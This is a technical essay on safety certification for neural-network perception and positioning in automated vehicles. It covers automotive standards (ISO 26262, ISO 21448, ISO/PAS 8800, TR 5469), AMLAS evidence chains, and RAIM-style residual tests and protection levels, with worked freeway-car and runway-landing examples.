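Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show why a hazard with a low ASIL may still need further analysis. At the chip maker Qualcomm, they analysed a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception software, typically a neural network, judges whether the road is suitable, and if it wrongly approves one, drivers could let go where they still need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis rated it S2 and C2, meaning that it could cause severe injuries that drivers could normally, but not always, prevent. ISO 26262 also considers how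 often the driving situation occurs, so a rare situation can lower that combination to QM, whereas ISO 21448 uses only severity and controllability to decide whether the analysis has to continue.

The analysts traced the hazard to a possible flaw in what the network had learned, and added a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is inside its permitted area. They assumed the remaining risk was too high without calculating it, so the example only illustrates a procedure. It still matters for the monitor approach, because a maker who rates the camera network QM must also analyse the network under ISO 21448.

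### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements together, so the developers must deal with the badly calibrated camera however they classify it. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so the developers take a safety requirement from ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 and assign it to the AI system.

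*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional processing around it stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system. In the freeway car, the code that cuts out the piece of map stays under ISO 26262. The paper's example is a network that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery, for which these two documents are enough. A system with cameras also needs ISO 21448.

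A requirement to keep the sideways error within 0.72 metres gives little guidance to the people who train the network. They have to refine it by defining which inputs the network must handle, which output errors matter, how to measure those errors, and what thresholds to set for them.

The data have their own lifecycle, with safety analysis, requirements, design, collection, verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis, the freeway network's developers might consider a reference receiver that is 0.3 metres off near tall buildings. The network would learn this error from the training data. Its wrong positions would then match test data recorded with the same receiver, so testing would not reveal the error.

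The architectural measures in ISO's annexes include redundancy, detection of inputs unlike the training data, and calibration of the network's confidence estimates. The design can still include a monitor, but the monitor now needs to cover only part of the requirement. If the network still cannot meet its share, the developers return to the vehicle-level design, where they could add a different kind of sensor or restrict the operating conditions, for example by disabling lane keeping when the sun is low and straight ahead.

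The evidence from all these steps goes into an assurance argument, which connects each safety claim to the tests and analyses that support it. After release, the maker collects field data, re-evaluates the argument periodically, and approves any retrained network again before installing it.

The specification does not set a fixed amount of evidence for each ASIL. ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because applications differ widely and the technology changes quickly. An informative annex tailors part 6 of ISO 26262 to machine learning, but much depends on the argument made for each project. Two competent assessors could therefore ask for quite different amounts of low-sun data for the same ASIL D requirement.

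### Where the network fits in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies an AI component by what it does in the system and by how well existing methods can establish its safety. The role determines the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the freeway car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can make automated decisions with it | The camera network, if no other part catches sideways errors below 2 metres |
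| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports suspected camera faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only in development; automated decisions are possible in the resulting function (B1) or not (B2) | A network that labels lane lines in training images |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The camera network behind a monitor that covers the full requirement |
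| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant on a separate processor |

The same camera network can be at level A1 or level C, depending on the architecture around it. Behind a full monitor it is at level C rather than D, because a worse network would trigger the monitor more often, and ISO/IEC give a change in how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. At every level except D, they allow only networks that finished learning before release.

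The technology class describes the available methods. A component is in Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards cover it only partly, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in Class III if nobody knows of suitable methods. The freeway network's inference code is in Class I. ISO/IEC considers deep learning models more likely to be in Class II or III.

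The freeway network's weights could reasonably be placed in Class II, because they are frozen, the output is a small correction within a known range, and a reference receiver can supply the right answer for every test image. But the definition of Class II refers to the necessary risk reduction, which depends on the car. The same weights might belong in Class II for a supervised car that is allowed one misleading position in a million hours, and in Class III for a driverless car that is allowed one in 100 million. The scheme also requires developers to know that their methods are good enough before they can claim Class II, which is what an assessor would dispute.

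TR 5469 offers a three-stage realization principle for components that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training), and the processing that produces outputs. At each stage, developers choose desirable properties, find methods to achieve them, and derive acceptance criteria. For low sun, the criterion at the data stage could be enough images with reference positions accurate to 5 centimetres. At the training stage, networks trained on different subsets of the data should all keep low-sun errors below the threshold. At the processing stage, the converted network in the car should give the same corrections as the original. Developers must then show, in an overall argument, that these criteria together satisfy the risk acceptance principle for the vehicle.

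### What the coming editions change

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes to define its scope. In BSI's consultation text, part 1 applies to Class I software without further conditions, and to Class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Part 1 mentions Class III only in a note, which says the concept of a SIL can apply to hardware that runs software of any class. A maker could therefore claim a SIL for the computer that runs a Class III network, but part 1 provides no way to claim one for the network itself. The draft of part 3, on software, is less clear. BSI's text lists Class I and then, after a semicolon, Classes II and III, without any condition or exclusion. Read alone, it could seem to allow Class III, which would make little sense because Class III components are defined by the lack of suitable methods. Part 1 is therefore the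 better guide. Both texts are consultation drafts, so the final wording may differ.

The third edition is close to publication. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the standards catalogue Genorma, whose summary of the changes says the edition refers to external guidance on AI. Albania's standards body lists part 3 as registered for final approval on 1 June. *Standards Development*, from the British industry group the 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition.

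TS 22440 is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, says part 1 contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that make AI systems safe, and for AI used as a development tool. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, only in April 2026. IEC 61508 could therefore provide a route for Class II before all the documents on that route are finished.

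Car makers will wait longer for standards that cover machine learning. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) announced that the third edition would adapt part 6 to machine learning, and gave 2027 as the earliest expected date. The *Automotive Standards Update* from the consultancy Omnex now gives the second quarter of 2028, and lists validation of machine learning among the gaps the committees still have to close. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* project page still lists part 7 as a working draft. Omnex expects the draft of a revised ISO 21448 at the end of 2028, and ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. A car maker that certifies the freeway network before these revisions are published has to combine the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 with the current versions of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

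### Requirements for the freeway network

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, can connect the evidence about a machine learning component in a safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: safety scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and developers return to an earlier stage if a check fails. The paper adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, but the original method suits the freeway network, which learns from examples with known answers.

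In scoping, engineers allocate a requirement to the network without referring to the technology. In this case, the network must supply a sideways position that, after filtering, keeps the car within its alert limit. In the requirements stage, the engineers translate this into terms the training team can use. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

**Input domain.** The network must work on mapped freeways in a stated region, at up to 130 kilometres per hour, with all six cameras running. The starting position must be within 1 metre sideways, 2 metres along the road and 2 degrees of heading. The car cannot check the error of its starting position, although it can check its speed and cameras. A second requirement is therefore that the network must report "no match" in at least 999 of 1,000 cases when the start is between 1 and 4 metres off. The network of Miao and colleagues has no such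 output, so the developers would have to add one and train it with starting positions from neighbouring lanes.

The error measure is the sideways distance between the network's estimate of the vehicle's position in the lane and its surveyed position. An error above 0.5 metres counts as large, which leaves 0.22 metres of the alert limit for the filter and for inertial drift between corrections. The developers can still use the mean error to track training, but ISO/IEC warn that such accuracy measures are generally not enough to establish safety.

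**Thresholds.** Each condition gets its own limit. The last column gives the number of independent test cases that, without a single large error, would support the limit with 95 per cent confidence:

| Condition | Share of driving | Permitted large errors | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Night | 13% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
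| Low sun | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Together, these limits allow about one large error in 22,000 matches. Low sun would account for 45 per cent of these errors, although it makes up only 2 per cent of driving, and a single average would not show this. Even the separate limits are based on a typical driver, and someone who commutes west every evening drives in low sun far more often.

AMLAS groups data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For relevance, the recording cars need the same camera model as the production car, mounted in the same place. Accuracy concerns the reference positions. For balance, low sun should make up much more than 2 per cent of the data. Completeness means covering the whole input domain, including concrete and asphalt, fresh and worn markings, and wet and dry roads.

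TR 5469 ties these properties to the hazard analysis. The data must contain every hazardous scenario the analysis found, along with its reasonable variations, in sufficient number and diversity. The network's results must also remain stable when an input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant. TR 5469 suggests checking the variations with combinatorial testing, which developers already use for conventional software. If five factors, such as road surface and sun direction, have four values each, there are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values for any two factors. Testing only those 16 saves a great deal of driving, but it can miss an error that needs three factors at once, such as low sun on wet concrete with worn markings.

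**Test evidence.** A team independent of the developers tests the network on drives not used in training. Consecutive images show almost the same scene, so a thousand images from one minute of driving provide far fewer than a thousand independent cases. Skoglund and colleagues recommend also looking for failures using inputs with noise or other disturbances, cases designed by experts, and searches that use the model's gradients to find inputs likely to cause errors.

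They also treat their battery network as a sensor and apply the sensor failure modes listed in ISO 26262: values out of range, constant offsets, values stuck within the valid range, and oscillation. The list also applies to the camera network. A stuck network that always returned a correction of zero would look excellent in a test car whose filter already estimated its position to within 10 centimetres, so the testers have to shift the starting positions deliberately.

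AMLAS lets an assessor follow one hazard through the whole record. For low sun, the trail would run from the entry in the hazard analysis to the limit of 1 in 1,000, the data requirement, the training log and the independent test result. In the deployment stage, the engineers integrate the network into the car, test it in operational scenarios and log its erroneous behaviour. If 8 of the 3,000 low-sun cases produced large errors, the developers would return to the data stage and retrain the network. They would then need new test cases, because they would have used the old ones to guide the changes.

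The method relies on the vehicle-level engineers to allocate the right requirement. It also concentrates on development, a limitation that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out. The measures in ISO/PAS 8800 would have to cover operation.

### Can process evidence replace an error bound?

An assessor could approve every document in this chain and still be unable to calculate the integrity risk from them. With 360 independent matches per hour, the thresholds above allow a large error about once in 62 hours. The target is one undetected dangerous error in 100 million hours. If every large error led to a dangerous position, the rest of the car would have to catch all but one in 1.6 million of them. With thresholds a thousand times stricter, it could miss one in 1,600, but the daylight test alone would need 300 million independent cases.

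Supporters reply that ISO 26262 has never required such a number for software, only a strict development process. They argue that a network with equally strict controls should be treated the same way.

This is a fair point about the ASIL. But the network's developers, unlike conventional programmers, release it with known test failures, and someone has to decide whether these are rare enough. ISO 21448 calls for an acceptance criterion for this decision. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component, but this has not been done for Level 3 systems. Work on the missing measures has only begun. The project described in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* started in June 2026.

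The reply also covers only one of the two requirements in the freeway car's specification. The extended standards can support developing the positioning function to ASIL D, but following them does not show that misleading positions stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

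## Third view: certify an error bound using redundant measurements

Supporters of the third view start with the probability of a dangerous position error occurring without an alert, which process evidence does not establish. They treat the network as an imperfect sensor and ask how large its errors can become before comparison with other measurements reveals them. The assessor then certifies both the calculation that bounds the position error and the figures used in it.

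The method comes from satellite navigation in aviation, where it is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can also detect a fault, because if the distance to one satellite is wrong, usually no position fits all five. Aircraft receivers use this redundancy to detect faulty signals and to calculate a protection level. The idea has spread beyond aviation. According to Saleh and colleagues, the cellular standards body 3GPP included an integrity framework in Release 18 of its specifications.

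This approach appeals to car makers because the calculation is short, conventional software that developers can specify, review and test to ASIL D. The network can have any internal structure, as long as it supplies measurements with accurate error estimates.

### The residual test

Joerger, Chan and Pervan (2014), in *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM*, derive the version of the method that researchers have since adapted to cameras. Suppose the vehicle has $n$ measurements and $m$ unknown coordinates, with $n$ larger than $m$. Engineers approximate the relation between them as linear near the current estimate, and divide each measurement by its expected error so that all the noise has a standard deviation of one. This gives

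$$z = Hx + v + f$$

where $z$ contains the measurements, $x$ the true position, $v$ the noise and $f$ the faults. The matrix $H$ describes how each measurement changes when the position changes. If nothing is wrong, $f$ is zero. The least-squares estimate of the position is

$$\hat{x} = H^\dagger z, \qquad H^\dagger = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top$$

The residual $r$ is the part of the measurements that this estimate cannot explain:

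$$r = z - H\hat{x} = (I - HH^\dagger)(v + f)$$

The true position drops out because $(I - HH^\dagger)H = 0$, so the car can calculate $r$ without knowing where it is. For the same reason, any part of a fault that looks exactly like a change of position also drops out of the residual, and adds directly to the position estimate.

Without a fault, the squared length of the residual, $\|r\|^2$, follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-m$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $n-m$ squared Gaussian errors. A fault adds $\lambda^2 = \|(I - HH^\dagger)f\|^2$ to the average of $\|r\|^2$. The system raises an alert when $\|r\|^2$ exceeds a threshold $\tau^2$, which designers set from the acceptable rate of false alerts.

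Suppose the freeway car measures its sideways distance from the lane centre in three ways. A network that detects lane lines supplies one measurement from the left marking and one from the right, and the satellite position supplies the third. Each has an expected error of 0.10 metres. In units of 0.10 metres, $H$ is a column of three ones. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) uses the same example. The estimate is the average of the three measurements, and the residuals are their differences from that average. The residuals have two degrees of freedom, so the probability of a false alert is $e^{-\tau^2/2}$. Accepting a probability of one in 100,000 gives a threshold of $\tau^2 = 23.0$.

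The car is in the centre of its lane, so its true offset is zero. The network now mistakes an old roadworks line for the left marking, which shifts that measurement by 0.90 metres. With a little noise, the three measurements are 0.95, −0.05 and 0.00 metres. Their average is 0.30 metres, and the residuals are 0.65, −0.35 and −0.30 metres. When the residuals are expressed in units of 0.10 metres, their squares sum to 63.5, and the car raises an alert.

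If the old line is only 0.40 metres from the real one, the sum is 15.2 and the test raises no alert. The estimate is then off by 0.13 metres, which the car can tolerate. A protection level has to establish that every fault the test might miss causes only a tolerable error.

### From the test to a protection level

Engineers list the fault hypotheses, each a set $S$ of measurements that could be wrong at the same time, and give each a prior probability $p_S$. The protection level $PL$ is the smallest value that satisfies

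$$p_0\,P(|\hat{x}-x| > PL \mid \text{no fault}) + \sum_S p_S\,P(|\hat{x}-x| > PL,\ \|r\| < \tau \mid S) \;\le\; I - p_{NM}$$

Here $I$ is the permitted integrity risk and $p_{NM}$ is the total probability of fault combinations that the system does not check. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) assigns half of the available risk to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults.

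Nobody knows the size or direction of a future fault, so the calculation assumes the worst. For each hypothesis, it finds the slope $g_S$, the largest position error that a fault can cause per unit of residual. It then finds $\bar\lambda$, the size of fault residual that the test would miss with exactly the tolerated probability. That probability is the fault share of the risk divided by the sum of the $p_S$. The protection level is

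$$PL = \max_S(g_S)\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_x$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the expected error of the estimate and $k$ the number of standard deviations that the noise share of the risk requires.

For the freeway car, $I$ is 10⁻⁸, treated here as a probability per check for simplicity. Suppose each measurement is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, as Bruvik and colleagues assume for aircraft cameras. The three single faults have a total probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the test may miss at most one fault in 60,000, which makes $\bar\lambda$ about 8.9. A fault in one measurement moves the average by a third of the fault's size, and its slope is 0.041 metres. The fault term is therefore 0.36 metres. The noise term is 5.85 × 0.058, or 0.34 metres. Their sum is a protection level of 0.70 metres, just inside the alert limit of 0.72 metres. Spreading the hourly budget over 360 independent checks would raise the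 protection level to 0.80 metres.

This calculation leaves out pairs of faults. If faults occur independently, the three possible pairs have a total probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is three times the whole budget, so the system has to check for them. Two faulty measurements can move the estimate twice as far as one for the same residual, and the protection level rises to 1.06 metres. Dividing the risk differently would reduce this somewhat, since independent pairs are rare. Otherwise, each measurement would have to be accurate to about 7 centimetres, because the protection level is proportional to the expected errors.

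### A network that locks onto the neighbouring lane

Pairs of camera faults need not be independent. Suppose the network identifies the markings of the neighbouring lane as those of the car's own lane. Both lines are real and the right distance apart, and both measurements shift by 3.6 metres. All positions in the table are in metres:

| Situation | Left marking | Right marking | Satellite | Estimate | Test statistic | Threshold | Alert |
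|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 23.0 | No |
| Network one lane off | 3.65 | 3.55 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 864.5 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Network one lane off, no satellite signal | 3.65 | 3.55 | – | 3.60 | 0.5 | 19.5 | No |
| All three one lane off | 3.65 | 3.55 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.5 | 23.0 | No |

The disagreement between measurements is very large when the satellite measurement is included. Without it, the test statistic is the same as in the fault-free case, even though the car is a whole lane away from the position its software calculates. Comparing the two markings can still reveal a fault in one of them, because the lane would then appear too wide or too narrow, but it cannot reveal a fault common to both.

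If every measurement shifts by the same distance $c$, the fault is $f = Hc$. The residual it causes is $(I - HH^\dagger)Hc = 0$, while the estimate moves by $H^\dagger Hc = c$. A lower threshold would not help, since there is no residual to detect. All three measurements could shift together if, for example, a reflected satellite signal supplied the starting position for the network's search.

*RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* (Uwineza and Farrell, 2023) explains that undetectable faults always exist once the number of faulty measurements exceeds $n-m$. This limit is two with the satellite measurement and one without it, so the lane shift cannot be detected if the satellite signal is lost. In some geometries, faults can be undetectable even at the limit. In the paper's simulated satellite example with 11 or more measurements, some combinations of exactly $n-m$ faults were undetectable.

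Even when the test detects the lane shift, the car should respond carefully. Some receivers look for a subset of measurements that agree and exclude the others. Joerger and Pervan show that this avoids interruptions but adds integrity risk, because the receiver may exclude the wrong measurement. In this case, if the car drops either marking, the remaining two measurements disagree by more than 3.5 metres. If it drops the satellite measurement, the two markings agree to within 0.10 metres. The car would therefore discard its only correct measurement and continue as if it had removed the fault.

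An expected satellite error of 0.10 metres is also optimistic for this purpose. Certified products offer protection levels of about 2 metres at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would correspond to an expected error of roughly 0.4 metres if the errors were Gaussian. At 0.4 metres, the test would still miss a whole-lane shift only about once in 60,000 times. But it would usually miss a shared camera error of 1.5 metres, leaving the estimate 1.45 metres off. The satellite monitor in the first view had much the same limitation. If both markings can be wrong by any amount, the bound has to depend on the satellite measurement alone, however precise the camera is.

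Engineers could narrow the hypothesis to shifts of exactly one lane, which even the less accurate satellite measurement can detect. They would then need evidence that glare, worn paint or a misaligned camera cannot move both measurements by about a metre.

More points on the same markings would not help either. Thirty points average out pixel noise much better than two, but they all shift when the network chooses the wrong lane. The threshold also rises with the number of measurements, so the shared shift needed to reach it on average grows from 0.56 to 0.68 metres, again assuming an expected error of 0.10 metres for every measurement.

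### The test applied to runway corners

Two studies have developed this approach for neural networks, both for aircraft landing. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image. The corners' real-world positions are known. Each corner provides a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, so there are eight measurements for the six coordinates of the aircraft's pose (three for position, three for orientation), leaving two degrees of freedom, as in the lane example.

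The network predicts each pixel coordinate and a standard deviation for it. Its training loss penalises an error less when the predicted uncertainty is large, but also penalises large uncertainties, to keep the network from predicting high uncertainty everywhere. The researchers used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public dataset that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues describe in *LARD* (2023) as mostly synthetic, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. They cropped each image around the runway beforehand. The network they chose for the integrity tests had a mean error of 0.80 pixels. Its predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

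On ordinary validation images, the test statistic closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve. The researchers had also seen the network place the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They reproduced this error in every validation case by moving the reference points, and the statistic clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

This is good evidence that the test catches a gross error in part of the runway outline. But it covers only one type of fault at one large size, and the researchers split the images into training and validation sets at random, so both sets could contain pictures of the same runway. They also note that the test weakens as the corners' pixel errors become more correlated, and fails completely when the correlation is perfect.

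In aviation, the equivalent of choosing the neighbouring lane is choosing a parallel runway of the same size. A network that did so would shift all four corners consistently and leave no residual. The successor dataset, *LARD 2.0* (2026), adds images from other virtual globes and flight simulators. It also covers airports with several runways, so researchers could now test for this confusion.

### Bounds on all six coordinates

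Valentin and colleagues detected faults but did not calculate protection levels. Bruvik and colleagues added protection levels for all six pose coordinates. They define a fault as a corner whose error departs from the Gaussian model, for example because the network has confused it with another feature. Such a fault can corrupt both of the corner's pixel coordinates.

Their example is a simulated runway, 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen by a 12-megapixel camera. They gave every pixel coordinate independent Gaussian noise of one pixel. They set the permitted integrity risk and the false-alert probability to 10⁻⁵ each, and the probability of a fault in each corner to 10⁻⁴. With four corners and six unknowns, only faults in a single corner are detectable, so they monitored only those.

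At 2 kilometres from the runway, the protection levels were over 700 metres along the approach and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically. The bound along the approach is so large because, when the camera views the runway from straight ahead, moving forward and tilting the nose change the image in almost the same way. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the camera had to determine only the three position coordinates, and the bounds fell to under 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically.

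The bounds tighten as the aircraft approaches, because the corners spread out in the image. They are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the protection level. Adding points along the runway edges also tightens the bounds. The noise term falls as the inverse square root of the number of points, and the fault term falls faster, as the inverse 3/4 power. At 1 kilometre, the bound along the approach fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20.

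These figures show how large the bounds would be if the assumptions held. The researchers simulated the pixel errors directly and left testing a network on real runway images for later work, so nobody yet knows how often actual errors would stay inside the bounds.

The risk budget is also far larger than the freeway car's. With a total fault probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a fault share of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the test may miss one fault in 80, compared with one in 60,000 for the car. Pairs of faulty corners have a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is tiny compared with the budget of 10⁻⁵ here but six times the car's entire budget. Four corners would therefore give no valid protection level for a full pose at the car's target, however sharp the camera.

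### What a road version would need

The geometry is more favourable for a car. One pixel of the simulated camera covers 0.27 metres at 2 kilometres but only 4 millimetres at 30 metres, where a car can see its lane markings. Car cameras usually have a wider view and coarser pixels, but pixel noise is still unlikely to be the main problem. The road surface and the inertial unit also help determine the car's height and orientation, so the problem resembles the easier case with three unknowns.

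But the network has to supply separate measurements. Miao and colleagues' network returns a single position correction, which a residual test can compare with the satellite position but cannot check for internal consistency. A road version would need a network that reports individual lane lines, signs and poles, each with its own uncertainty and matched to an object on the map. Signs and poles help because they do not repeat every 3.6 metres as lane lines do. If the network has placed the vehicle in the wrong lane, the measurement of a correctly matched roadside sign will be inconsistent with that lane, even without a satellite signal.

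The fault hypotheses must also match how cameras fail. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), on camera positioning for drones, notes that one bad visual feature corrupts two or three measurements at once, so methods that allow for only one faulty measurement are not enough. For the car, the hypotheses must include "all lane markings shifted together", with its own probability.

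*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates protection levels for a satellite and inertial system, without a neural network, on two drives in Hong Kong. It includes faults that affect every satellite in a constellation such as GPS, and gives each constellation a fault probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of a single satellite. The method, solution separation, calculates how far the estimated position would move if each suspect group of measurements were left out. A road version could treat the lane markings as one such group.

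Their results also show that road positioning is far from meeting the car's requirement. No error exceeded its protection level, but the average horizontal protection level was 12.9 metres on the more open route and 26.0 metres among tall buildings, compared with an alert limit of 15 metres. Correction services would reduce the errors considerably, but they also found a problem that would remain with better sensors. On the open route, slowly changing errors common to the satellites pushed the position about 7 metres north on average. As a result, 79 per cent of the horizontal errors exceeded three times the system's own standard deviation, although its Gaussian model predicted at most 0.27 per cent.

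Hu and colleagues covered such offsets by allowing for a constant error of up to 2 metres in each satellite distance. The car would need a similar allowance for camera errors, such as a slight misalignment that shifts every marking in the same direction.

The basic residual test also has difficulty with faults that began several seconds ago, because it uses measurements from one moment while the freeway car's filter carries information forward. Earlier bad measurements have already influenced the filter's prediction, so removing only the newest one leaves part of the error behind and makes the fault look smaller than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method, which keeps a 15-second history.

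### What the calculation takes on trust

The method derives a bound on position error from assumptions about the measurements. An assessor can verify every step of the derivation and still have no assurance that the assumptions hold.

**Calibrated uncertainties.** The noise term for the car uses 5.85 standard deviations, a distance that Gaussian errors exceed about once in 200 million cases. The runway validation set contains about 10,000 pixel errors, enough to check the middle of the distribution but too few to check it at 5.85 standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues defend the Gaussian model partly by arguing that many small independent errors add up to a bell curve. That argument works best near the centre of the distribution, and the error from misidentifying a marking is neither small nor independent of what else is in the image. One response is to fit the tail to data instead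 of assuming its shape.

If the network is overconfident about each measurement separately, the residuals are too large and the car raises more alerts, so the mistake tends to be noticed. Correlated errors make the residuals smaller instead. Suppose each marking really has an expected error of 0.10 metres, but the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the measurements then has a standard deviation of only 0.04 metres, compared with 0.14 for independent errors, so the measurements appear to agree very well. The error of their average is 0.10 metres instead of 0.07, so the protection level is too small, and the test does not detect this. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* cites correlated, non-Gaussian camera errors as a particular reason for its caution about unvalidated bounds.

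*Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) describes an aviation scheme in which receivers get fault probabilities from an integrity support message, along with the error model and the faults to monitor. These figures are based on long records of satellite behaviour. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no such record exists for neural networks that locate points in images, so their fault probability of 10⁻⁴ is a placeholder.

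For single faults, the protection level depends only weakly on this number. In the lane example, raising the probability a hundredfold, to one in 100, increases the bound only from 0.70 to 0.74 metres. The number matters far more for combinations of faults. No test can detect an arbitrary fault in all three measurements, so the probability of all three being faulty has to fit within the budget of 10⁻⁸. Even if faults are independent, each measurement must therefore be faulty less often than about once in 460 checks. Above that rate, no valid protection level exists. A network could well exceed it in low sun, even if its average rate over all driving is much lower.

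Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the list of faults is incomplete. They stopped monitoring constellation-wide faults but still counted their probability as unmonitored risk. That risk was 3 × 10⁻⁴, above the budget of 10⁻⁷, so the system correctly gave no protection level at any of the 1,311 moments. This safeguard works only for faults that someone has already identified and assigned a probability.

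Suppose the developers had not considered that the network might detect the neighbouring lane's markings. The freeway car has lost its satellite signal and relies on the two markings of its lane, each with an expected error of 0.07 metres. The developers have assumed that the markings fail independently, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the figure that Joerger and Pervan use for a satellite. The probability of a double fault then seems to be only 10⁻¹⁰, well within the budget. When the network detects the wrong lane, the two markings still agree, and the car calculates a protection level of 0.68 metres. This is below the alert limit, so the car keeps driving with a position error of 3.6 metres.

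## Third view: certify an error bound using a learned error distribution

The residual test needs several measurements that can contradict each other, and it assumes their expected errors are correct. Other supporters of the third view train a network to predict how wrong a measurement or position may be under present conditions, make the prediction conservative, and calculate the protection level from it. This approach also suits a network that returns only a single position correction, such as the one by Miao and colleagues.

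The main advantage of this approach is availability. Suppose the freeway network's sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres in most conditions but 0.30 metres in low sun, which makes up 2 per cent of driving. A single bell curve that covers the tails of both has to be as wide as the low-sun curve. At the freeway car's target of 10⁻⁸, again treated as a probability per check, the protection level would be 1.72 metres. This exceeds the alert limit of 0.72 metres, so the car could never use the position. If a network can recognise low sun, the protection level falls to 0.57 metres for the other 98 per cent of driving, and the car can use the position in those conditions without a better sensor.

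### A protection level from a camera and a map

In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021), Gupta and Gao of Stanford calculated protection levels from a single camera and a 3D lidar map. Their software draws the map as it would look from an estimated position. One network compares this drawing with the camera image and estimates the position error. A second network predicts the standard deviations and correlations of that estimate.

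The predicted standard deviations mainly reflect noise of the kind found in the training data, so they can be too small when an image is unusual. To allow for this, the software repeats the comparison from 24 nearby positions, chosen at random up to 1 metre away in each direction and rotated by up to 5 degrees. Subtracting each known shift gives 24 estimates of the same error. A perfect network would give identical estimates, according to the geometric rule that Salay and Czarnecki's partial specification suggested for the freeway network. Disagreement among the estimates therefore indicates that the network is unreliable for this image.

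The software gives less weight to answers far from the median, and combines all of them into a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{24} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(e;\, e_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Here $e_i$ is the error estimated from the $i$-th position, $\sigma_i$ is its predicted standard deviation and $w_i$ is its weight. A mixture's tail has no simple formula, so a numerical search finds the distance on each side beyond which half the permitted integrity risk lies. The larger of the two distances is the protection level.

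Gupta and Gao used KITTI, a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe. They trained on 11,455 images from six drives and tested on 4,441 images from a seventh. The sideways bound failed in about 1 per cent of cases, which matched the permitted integrity risk of 0.01 per image. When they left out the extra positions and used only the predicted standard deviations, it failed in 5 per cent. In cases where the bound held and was below the alert limit of 0.85 metres, it exceeded the actual sideways error by 0.49 metres on average. That limit is the figure for a mid-size car before any deduction for orientation errors.

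The permitted risk of 0.01 is a million times the freeway car's target, even if that target applies to each image instead of each hour. At 360 independent checks per hour, the bound would fail 3.6 times an hour. Many of the failures in the test occurred while the protection level was above the alert limit, so the car would have received an alert. When Gupta and Gao set a lower permitted risk, either the failure rate did not fall accordingly, or the bounds and false alerts increased significantly. They already considered the number of false alerts too high at 0.01.

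The starting positions in both training and testing were at most 2 metres off, so this test, like that of Miao and colleagues, did not include a start in the neighbouring lane. With such a start, all 24 answers could cluster in the wrong lane, and the protection level would be small.

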